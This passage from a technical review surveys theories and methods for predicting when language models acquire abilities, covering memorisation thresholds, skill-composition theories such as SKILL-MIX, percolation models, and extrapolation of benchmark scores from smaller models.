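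To test this, they trained models on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, compared with 100,000 steps for smaller numbers of urns. The crossover time did grow faster than linearly. The last two crossovers departed from the predicted curve because the models moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula implied. The team also lowered the learning rate during these runs, since models trained at a constant rate tended to stop short of full memorisation. Small changes in the learning-rate schedule could remove this benefit, so the results support the predicted faster-than-linear trend more strongly than any exact crossover time.

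Because of the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings a model closer to the general solution. In their own regression models, the outputs moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one. They extrapolate that such models would probably memorise eventually, though the models that stopped short at a constant learning rate are a reason for caution. Under the formula, a model can also generalise indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

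### Learning speed and capacity

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the circuits behind this change and found evidence for two thresholds with different causes. Their two-layer transformers learned to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, and each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of chains.

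With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised without ever forming the best general circuit. Above that number, they first formed an induction head that estimated the probabilities from the context. They memorised later, and the delay grew with the number of chains. Extrapolating this growth, the team estimated that memorising never takes over above about 7,000 chains. A second method, based on the share of chains that a model memorised, gave about 5,000.

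The team attributes the first threshold to which circuit learns faster. If one circuit already predicts better, the network relies on it more and the other receives a weaker learning signal. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit the network ends up using, even if the other would eventually have been better. To test this, the team slowed the general circuit's learning by weakening the updates to the attention it depends on, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead gave the network the identity of each chain, which made memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold.

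Slowing a circuit's learning does not change the loss or the complexity of the finished strategies, so a prediction based only on those two quantities would have missed the first shift. Refitting Wurgaft's constants might account for that shift, but only after somebody had trained the altered models. Chance also matters near this threshold. When the team trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 chains, some formed the general circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, much like the two groups in Zhao's experiments.

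The second threshold seems to reflect limited capacity, because a network must store every chain to memorise them. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the stored probabilities lowered the threshold about tenfold. The team did not make the same change in the full transformer, so the evidence for this cause is less direct.

### What a forecaster has to know first

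Both formulas compare strategies that researchers had already identified. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had worked out the trigonometric method that trained networks use. For urns, the two predictors come from standard statistics. Gibson's chains require four predictors, because a network can memorise or generalise using either the overall frequency of each state or the transitions between states. Wurgaft's formula also fails at the very start of training, when the model does not yet resemble either predictor.

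A language model probably has many more candidate strategies, and Varma and colleagues expect its circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Their explanation of the sharp jump in grokking may not apply to language models, because it requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between.

Complexity is also hard to measure. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Wurgaft's team compressed the code and data for each predictor with four standard tools and took the smallest result. In three classification set-ups, this method gave the two predictors about the same complexity when there were few tasks, although the transformers clearly favoured memorising. For those set-ups, the team multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by five, which improved the fit. Since they chose this correction after seeing the mismatch, the results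 from those three set-ups do not count as successful predictions.

The constants may also change with model size. When the team widened the feedforward layers, which process each token's representation between attention steps, the fitted β fell and the models memorised more. This suggests that larger models penalise complexity less. But the main experiments used only three widths, from 32 to 512, which gives little basis for extrapolating β to a language model with layers thousands of units wide.

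## Predictions from combining skills

Wurgaft's formula compares two complete strategies for one narrow task, but ordinary text requires many abilities at once, from grammar and arithmetic to knowledge of particular facts. Several theories therefore describe a language model by the simple skills it has learned and treat a complex ability as a combination of them. They predict when a model will gain a skill or combination from how often the skills occur in the training data and how texts combine them.

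### Learning skills in order of frequency

Dai and Zheng built their account of data mixing on the quantization model, which comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). As in their account, a network learns all-or-nothing skills in order of frequency. The frequencies follow a power law, so the kth most common skill helps with a share of samples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Suppose each sample depends on a single skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the sample from b to a. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

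$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. On the samples that need a particular skill, the loss drops suddenly when the network learns it. These drops come at different model sizes, so the average over all samples falls smoothly.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size N, and the part of the loss that training can remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If data are the limit instead, and the network needs τ examples to learn a skill, then from D samples it can learn only the skills that help with at least a fraction τ/D of them. That part of the loss then falls more slowly, as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. By the same reasoning, a skill that helps with one sample in a million and takes 1,000 examples to learn should appear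 after about a billion samples. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities this way, but they did not try it on a language model.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" first tested its theory by training small networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to compute whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1, and some tasks were much more common than others. The average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each task dropped suddenly, generally earlier for the more common tasks. Because the researchers built the data to satisfy the theory's assumptions, this result shows only that the mechanism can work.

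Michaud and colleagues then looked at Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size. On most, it fell at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if those tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be due to chance.

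To estimate how common the skills are, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. Pythia's loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent α = 0.083, so under the theory, group size should fall with rank with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result gives the theory little support because it is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Pythia's 0.083 and the 0.35 in the corrected Chinchilla formula.

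The predicted relation between the two exponents fits less well. A size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of about 0.26, but the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model to derive a scaling law for training that repeats a limited dataset. Repetition does not add new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is.

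### A graph of skills and texts

If most text depends on several skills, a theory of emergence has to account for combinations of skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) represents language as a graph that connects each short piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. For example, to work out who feared violence in "The councillors refused the protesters a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to resolve the pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and protests.

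The theory uses hypothetical multiple-choice questions about each text and assumes that a model's loss on them closely tracks its excess loss, which is its total loss minus the unavoidable loss E. This helps explain how a tiny change in total loss can matter. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss is only about 1 per cent lower than Gopher's, but its excess loss is about 14 per cent lower.

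A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts requiring it that the model understands. If the model fails on a text, the failure counts against every skill the text needs, even if only one of them caused it. This makes the estimate pessimistic, but the theory then doesn't need to define what it means to combine skills.

The crucial assumption is that each text needs k randomly chosen skills. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of texts. If a tenth of all texts were mathematical and needed skills that no other texts needed, the model could fail on all of them and have no mathematical skill. Random mixing rules this out, because a small set of texts cannot contain most of the texts that need each of many different skills.

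Let θ be the share of texts that the model fails on. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ whenever (in a rearranged but equivalent form)

$$k\theta\left[x\log\frac{x}{\alpha} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-\alpha}\right] > H(\theta), \qquad x = \alpha\beta$$

Here α is a share of skills, not the exponent in the quantization model. $H(\theta) = -\theta\log\theta - (1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$ reflects how many different sets of texts the model could fail on. The left-hand side reflects how unlikely it is that any one of those sets would do so much damage to a share α of the skills. With eight skills per text, the condition gives these guarantees:

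| Texts the model fails on | Highest error rate on at least 80% of skills |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 16% |

If each text needs 16 skills instead of eight, the 31 per cent falls to 24 per cent. Arora and Goyal therefore predict that complex text teaches skills better than simple text, provided the loss falls equally fast on both. They knew of no study that had tested this.

### From single skills to combinations

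The theorem also applies to pairs of skills. Suppose a larger model fails on half as many texts as a smaller one. If the texts are joined at random in pairs, and a failure on either text counts as a failure on the joined text, the larger model's failure rate on joined texts is about the same as the smaller model's on single texts. Each joined text needs 2k random skills, which can be treated as k random pairs of skills. Since the failure rate and the number of connections are the same as before, the theorem gives the larger model the same guarantee on pairs of skills that the smaller one had on single skills.

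Joining more texts extends the result to larger groups of skills. If the excess loss falls to a quarter, the guarantee covers groups of four. Arora and Goyal estimate that a tenfold increase in both parameters and data halves the excess loss (the corrected constants give a reduction by a factor of about 2.3). Each such increase therefore doubles the size of the groups covered and takes about 100 times the compute.

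These are lower bounds, so a model that does better does not contradict them. They also depend on how well the smaller model handled single skills, which the theory does not predict.

If the theory is right, models must be able to use combinations of skills that were missing from their training data, because there are too many to include. A set of 1,000 skills contains about 41 billion groups of four and 8.25 trillion groups of five. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would make 14 billion passages of 100 tokens. Even if each passage showed a different group of four skills, the passages would cover only a third of those groups, and with five skills per passage they would cover less than 0.2 per cent of the groups of five. A corpus ten times as large could in principle cover all the groups of four, but still under 2 per cent of the groups of five.

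### Asking models to combine skills

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a test. It uses 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). The test randomly picks k of these skills and one of 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or duelling. The model must then write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that illustrate all k skills. Its answer gets full marks only if it uses every skill correctly, stays on topic, makes sense and keeps to the length limit.

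GPT-4 graded each answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Models had three attempts at each combination, of which the best counted. In a stricter version of the test, the team gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned its name, and removed the 17 most common skills. These are the shares of combinations that earned full marks:

| Model and version | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
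|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, stricter | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B, original | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B, stricter | 22% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The theory, published before the test, predicted that larger models handle larger combinations. The LLaMA-2 results support this for pairs of skills, on which the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 5, 22 and 28 per cent. On groups of three, however, the 13-billion model scored 5 per cent and the 70-billion model 2 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did no better than LLaMA-2 70B on pairs or groups of three. None of these comparisons tests the predicted rate, because that would require models that differ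 in both size and data by known factors.

Automated grading is a weakness. The grader could reward an answer for naming a skill without using it, and the stricter version shows that this happened. Withholding credit for skills named in the answer, with common skills still included, cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on groups of three from 20 to 10 per cent, though GPT-4's fell only from 68 to 63. Graders also gave related models higher marks. LLaMA-2 70B gave its own answers full marks on 90 per cent of pairs, while GPT-4 gave them full marks on 28 per cent. But even LLaMA-2 70B ranked GPT-4 first on groups of three or more, so GPT-4's lead does not depend on marking its own work. Human graders would not easily have solved the problem, because five researchers who tried grading disagreed with one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

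Yu and colleagues also estimated how often GPT-4 was producing new combinations. They multiplied upper estimates of how common the skills and topics are in a large web corpus by the number of sentences in it. By this estimate, a given combination of five skills and a topic had at most a 7 per cent chance of appearing in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent of combinations in the stricter test, so more than a third of its successes should have been new.

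This margin is thin. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) later put the chance of a combination appearing in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens at 11 per cent, and notes that GPT-4 may have trained on more. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu's team could check only for pairs. The case is stronger for groups of six, because GPT-4 succeeded on 8 per cent of them and the estimated chance of a combination appearing was at most 0.1 per cent.

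### Training on small combinations

Zhao and Kaur's team asked whether a small model could learn to combine skills from examples. They had GPT-4 write nearly 14,000 short texts, each illustrating one, two or three skills, and used them to train LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B further. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The team then tested the models on other kinds, such as logic and reasoning about what people believe, which had appeared in these texts only one at a time. The table gives the share of combinations of these held-out skills that earned full marks:

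| Model and further training | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Single skills only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Single skills only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| One to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Practice with single skills helped much less than practice with combinations, so most of the gain came from learning to combine skills. Because GPT-4 had written the training texts and graded the answers, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, grade LLaMA-2's answers on the full set of skills. Claude's marks were higher overall but showed a similar improvement.

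The team thinks the gains on groups of four and five skills go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts. But both models had already been trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, some of which presumably combines four or more skills, so the extra training may have brought out an ability they partly had already. Each condition also had only one training run.

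The result means that forecasters cannot predict how well a model combines skills from its size and pretraining loss alone. Training on fewer than 14,000 texts raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 8 to 49 per cent on groups of three skills. The kind of text mattered more than the amount. On groups of four from the full set of skills, LLaMA-2 scored 11 per cent after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, but 1 per cent after training on about 10,000 texts that combined no more than two. These gains all came from imitating examples, and whether rewards can also teach a model to combine skills is a separate question.

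### Combining shapes, colours and sizes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used images in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* because language skills are hard to separate cleanly. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations. They measured each remaining combination's distance from the training set by counting the features that would have to change.

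This distance predicted the order of learning. The models first learned the combinations they had seen, then those one change away, at around the 20th pass through the data, and finally the combination two changes away, at around the 40th. The order was the same when the team added background colour as a fourth feature. The pattern held only partly for photographs of faces, where the features were gender, smiling and hair colour. The model learned one unseen combination before it had mastered those in the training data, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to an imbalance between men and women in the data.

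The most distant combination appeared suddenly because the model mastered colour last, and the picture could not be right without it. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct. Like other all-or-nothing scores, this can make progress look sudden, and averaging the three probabilities would have made it look smooth. But the scoring rule does not determine the order in which the model learned them.

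They describe the timing with a simple formula. If a model has a probability p of acquiring each of n basic abilities at any training step, and never loses one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With p = 0.01, the model has a 50% chance of having one ability after 69 steps, two after 123, four after 183 and eight after 248. Doubling the number of abilities adds roughly 60 steps each time, so the model should acquire large combinations soon after small ones. The formula assumes that the model learns each ability independently and can combine abilities as soon as it has them.

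Another of the team's experiments shows how the second assumption can fail. When small size was correlated with triangles in the training images, the model drew small triangles even when asked for small circles. Training it further on one of the missing combinations did not correct this. The model had seen both circles and small shapes, but shape and size had not varied independently enough in the data for it to learn to treat them as separate.

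### Thresholds in networks of skills

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that competence on combinations improves gradually, but other theories that use similar graphs predict a threshold. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) treats learning as a chain reaction, in which a model can learn a skill from a text once it knows all the other skills in that text. Suppose one text needs skill A, another needs A and B, and a third needs B and C. The model learns A from the first, then B, then C. Without the first text, it learns none of them. Across a large collection, the number of skills learned through such chains rises sharply when the ratio of texts to skills passes a certain value.

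Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, apply a threshold to combinations of skills. They link two skills if the two appear together often enough in the training texts, and assume that a model can combine any two skills joined by a chain of links. In a large random network, almost all the chains are short until the average skill has one link. Past this threshold, a single connected group grows to contain about 58 per cent of the skills at an average of 1.5 links, and 80 per cent at two. For 1,000 skills, the threshold is only 500 linked pairs out of nearly 500,000 possible pairs.

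In Nayak and Varshney's theory, advanced skills need simpler ones first and more examples together, so each level of difficulty has its own threshold. Performance on a task that draws on several levels can therefore rise, plateau and rise again. If this is right, a plateau does not show that a model family has reached its limit. However, they compare the theory only with known patterns, such as Chinchilla's balance of size and data, and do not measure the links in any real training text.

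In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained models on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. A thing could have only properties from its own class, and the training text showed only some of the valid pairs. If the text describes both men and lawyers as walking, and men as stoic, a model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. It would have no similar basis for inferring that a lawyer can ring, because the text describes only telephones as ringing.

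Percolation theory studies when scattered links join into one large cluster. It predicts that such chains connect most of a class once there are about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ pairs of a thing and a property, where |E| is the number of things and |K| the number of properties. A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties needs about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Doubling the number of properties raises the number of pairs needed by 41 per cent.

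In an experiment by Lubana and colleagues, a small transformer learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which verbs could join which subjects and objects. It began to generalise about which descriptions fitted which things only later, and its ability to unscramble descriptive sentences improved soon afterwards. When the researchers added more descriptive properties, this last change came later, but the timing of the earlier ones didn't change. They report that the percolation model predicts the shift, but they developed the model to explain a delay they had already seen.

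### Which skills, and how texts mix them

The researchers chose the skills in all the experiments. Nobody knows whether a language model divides its knowledge along the same lines, and a different list could change how many skills a task seems to combine. Arora and Goyal reply that their theorem holds for any list, as long as there are far fewer skills than texts. Because it is so general, it can't be used to predict which particular skills a model will have. A guarantee that covers 80 per cent of skills may leave out the one a forecaster cares about. Michaud's method of grouping tokens is meant to find the skills inside the model instead, but it has worked only roughly, and only on a very small model.

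Real texts also do not mix skills at random. Legal reasoning occurs with legal vocabulary far more often than with cooking terms. Such a link can keep a model from combining skills in new ways, as with the diffusion model that could not draw small circles. Arora and Goyal defend the assumption of random mixing with the councillors example, since ambiguous pronouns can appear in texts about almost anything. They also allow for a corpus divided into fields, such as news, science and code, with skills mixed at random only within each.

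This makes the assumption more realistic but the forecast harder, because competence in a field then depends on how far the loss has fallen in that field, which the theory cannot predict. A forecaster could use data mixing laws to estimate the loss in each field, but would still have to subtract the unavoidable part, which Arora and Goyal point out cannot be calculated from the text alone.

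## Predictions from small models to large ones

A developer can't tell from a guarantee about skills in general whether a planned model will solve mathematical word problems. To forecast the score on a particular test, researchers usually measure a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the planned model. The curve shows a trend only if the smaller models already do better than chance, so researchers have developed several newer methods to look for a signal in models that don't.

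### From compute to loss to accuracy

The standard method has two steps. Researchers first fit the loss of small models against the compute that went into them. If every budget is divided between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues reduces to a single power law, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show:

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

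C is compute and K is a constant. With the corrected exponents, ab/(a+b) is about 0.18, so increasing compute tenfold removes about a third of the excess loss.

The second step converts the loss into a score. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe the widely used logistic curve, which has the form

$$\text{accuracy} = g + \frac{h}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

where g is the score from guessing and h is how far the score can rise above it. $L_0$ is the loss at which a model has made half of that rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. In a variant by Bhagia and colleagues, which Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, the middle quantity is the loss on the task itself instead of the loss on general text.

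Suppose that E is 1.82 and that a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOPs has an excess loss of 0.30 nats. The test has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the best possible score is 85 per cent. With invented values of 1.95 for $L_0$ and 50 for k, the two steps give:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | If the true loss is 0.03 higher | If it is 0.03 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
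| $10^{22}$ | 2.120 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.018 | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.951 | 54% | 36% | 74% |
| $10^{25}$ | 1.907 | 79% | 65% | 84% |

An error of 0.03 nats is about 1.5 per cent of the loss, close to the average error of Shukor's mixing laws. An error of this size hardly matters when the loss is far above the threshold, but at $10^{24}$ FLOPs it means a forecaster cannot tell whether the model will answer a third or three-quarters of the questions correctly.

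Accuracy depends only on the gap between the loss $L$ and the threshold $L_0$, so an error of 0.03 nats in the threshold affects the prediction as much as an error of 0.03 nats in the loss. As with Du's thresholds, $L_0$ can't be located using only models that fall short of it, and here the models stop short at $10^{22}$ FLOPs. The loss also falls so slowly that, at $10^{24}$ FLOPs, a difference of 0.03 nats corresponds to a three- to fourfold difference in compute.

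OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) was an early success in predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones. According to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the report showed that developers could predict performance on a task from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. This worked for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree, but it did not show how to forecast an ability that none of them had.

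### How often the curves hold

Even where small models beat chance, accuracy may not follow a simple curve as models grow. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39 per cent), accuracy improved smoothly and fitted a simple function of the loss. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was very noisy, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

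Later papers cite this figure in stronger terms. Lourie and colleagues write that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, and Patel and colleagues write that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. The 2025 paper sorted tasks by the shape of their curves, which is different from fitting a curve to small models and checking it on large ones. The figure also describes one set of models and tasks, and the paper gives reasons to expect a different number for others.

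The comparison covered ten tasks that two research groups had both used. In Gadre's results, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction as the loss fell. In the other group's results, it followed a clean curve. The groups had set up the test differently, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Gadre's models covered a wider range of losses, and the trend was visible. A forecaster who sees no trend may therefore need more varied models. Even a clean trend may not hold if the test's format changes.

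The first step, predicting loss from compute, can also go wrong. Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The accuracy of the prediction depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, they could see one, but it predicted the larger model's loss poorly, and with 256 the prediction was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

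Even with good tuning, predictions far beyond the data remain uncertain. When the team fitted the law several times to independent sets of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimates of E varied widely. This affected their comparison of two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they rescale the network's internal values. According to the fitted curves, post-norm eventually does better if each design has its own E, but pre-norm stays ahead if both share the same E. The team preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better at the sizes they had trained.

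### Finetuning as a way to see past chance

Snell and colleagues looked for a signal in models that still score at chance when given only a few examples in the prompt. They finetuned the models, training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models began to improve at a higher loss, so the ability appeared in weaker models. With more finetuning data, improvement began at a still higher loss. If this shift is regular, a forecaster can measure it at several amounts of finetuning data and extrapolate to almost no data.

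The team describe performance with a bent line:

$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(T - L,\,0) + B$$

B is the score before the ability appears, A is the slope afterwards, and T is the loss at which improvement starts. They make T depend on the number of finetuning examples, n:

$$T(n) = k(\log n)^{\alpha} + c$$

They fit all the constants together, then set n to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and c = 1.70, models finetuned on 5,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.13, and those finetuned on 500 at 2.01. For a prompt with six examples, the formula gives 1.79. A forecaster whose best model had a loss of 1.90 could measure the first two points but would have to extrapolate to the third.

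The test used OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four benchmarks: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The team fitted the law only to the 3-billion-parameter models and checked it against the larger ones. The 3-billion-parameter models had not acquired the abilities, apart from three checkpoints that were marginally past the threshold on GSM8K but scored under 3 per cent. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one, which met the team's criterion for success.

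They then removed the most capable checkpoints from the fit to see how far ahead the method could reach:

| Benchmark | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the models used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from checkpoints weaker than these missed by more than 0.1 nats, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded, which the team attributes to noise. These distances are short compared with the thousandfold range of the GPT-4 forecasts. The larger OpenLLaMA models also already existed, so none of the four was a forecast of an unknown result.

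The team made one forecast that they couldn't check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16 per cent. The emergence law put the threshold 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss. On the LLaMA 2 scaling curve, that loss corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) trained on the same kind of data. The success criterion is therefore generous, because if 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, an error of 0.1 nats could put the necessary size off by a factor of two or more.

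Comparing training data may be a more practical use. The second version of OpenLLaMA differs from the first only in its pretraining text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models of each version, the team correctly predicted that the second would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss, measured on a common set of web text. This comparison, like choosing a data mixture, needs less precision than a forecast of model size because only the order of the thresholds matters.

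Nobody knows why finetuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that the model already has but that prompting alone doesn't reveal. The answer matters for harder tasks, such as those given to AI agents, which have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues suspect that finetuning would help less with these tasks, in which case there may be no shift in the threshold to extrapolate from.

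### Giving small models part of the answer

Another way to get small models off the floor is to make the test easier by a known amount. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models part of a correct solution, measure how accuracy rises with the amount of help, and then calculate what the score would be with none. They control the help with a hint level H, and the original test has H = 0. They tried three kinds:

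- **Truncation:** the model sees the first part of a worked solution, reworded so that it doesn't contain the final answer.
- **Masking:** the model sees the whole solution with some of its words hidden at random.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, influences the choice of every token. The program adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the tested model.

Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even in models that scored almost nothing without help. More help also had much the same effect as a larger model, so the team fitted one formula to both:

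$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from zero to one. F is the floor, where weak models score, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve. Above the floor, showing a given fraction of the solution has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 8, for example, showing another quarter of the solution raises accuracy as much as using ten times the compute. A small model shown half the solution then scores like an unaided model with 100 times its compute, so the forecaster can observe part of the curve that would otherwise be out of reach.

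The most detailed test evaluated Delphi, a series of open models trained with $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs, on GSM8K. Without hints, the models scored at floor level until training compute reached $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and the largest model scored 25.9 per cent. Logit mixing, fitted only to models with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, extrapolated a thousandfold in compute and predicted that score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

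Logit mixing was off by an average of 3.3 points across nine choices of which models to include, and its largest error was 6.6 points. These forecasts used several random seeds for most model sizes. With only the original seed for each compute budget, the average error was 10.2 points. Hints give small models a measurable score, but that score still varies by chance between training runs.

For model families that developers had already post-trained, the team averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. They tested Qwen and Gemma models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The ordinary curve, extrapolated from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100 per cent on AIME. It actually scored 12 per cent, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Across all the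 families and tests, including Delphi, the hinted laws cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Part of that gap is due to the weak baseline. A curve fitted to scores near zero can extrapolate to almost any score, so any method that constrained it would look good by comparison. The main comparison also leaves out combinations in which every model scored zero on the original test, because predicting them would be trivial. But a forecaster doesn't know beforehand that a larger model will fail too, and wrongly predicting that an ability will appear would be a serious error. The comparison doesn't measure how often the method would make that error in these cases.

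Each kind of help has limits. Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored at most 12 per cent even when given the whole solution through truncation, since they could barely use it. Beyond a tenfold extrapolation, forecasts from truncation and masking had large errors in opposite directions, and did well only when averaged. Logit mixing works better for weak models but needs a good teacher that splits text into the same tokens. For the post-trained families, the team used a teacher from the same family, and the forecasts were poor. All three methods also require correct solutions, which will be harder to collect for problems that almost no one can solve.

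### Pooling models from many developers

A developer with only a few models of its own can borrow information from everyone else's. Compute is a poor common scale for this, because some families get much more ability out of the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced it with a few shared ability factors, inferred from standard benchmarks:

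$$\text{accuracy}_m \approx \sigma(\beta\cdot S_m + \alpha), \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$S_m$ is a short list of numbers that describes model m. In the first equation, a model's family no longer matters once these numbers are known. In the second, each number rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate $\theta_f$ and from a starting level $\nu_f$ that differ between families.

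The team applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the main directions in which data vary, to the benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. The first was close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised reasoning and the third emphasised programming.

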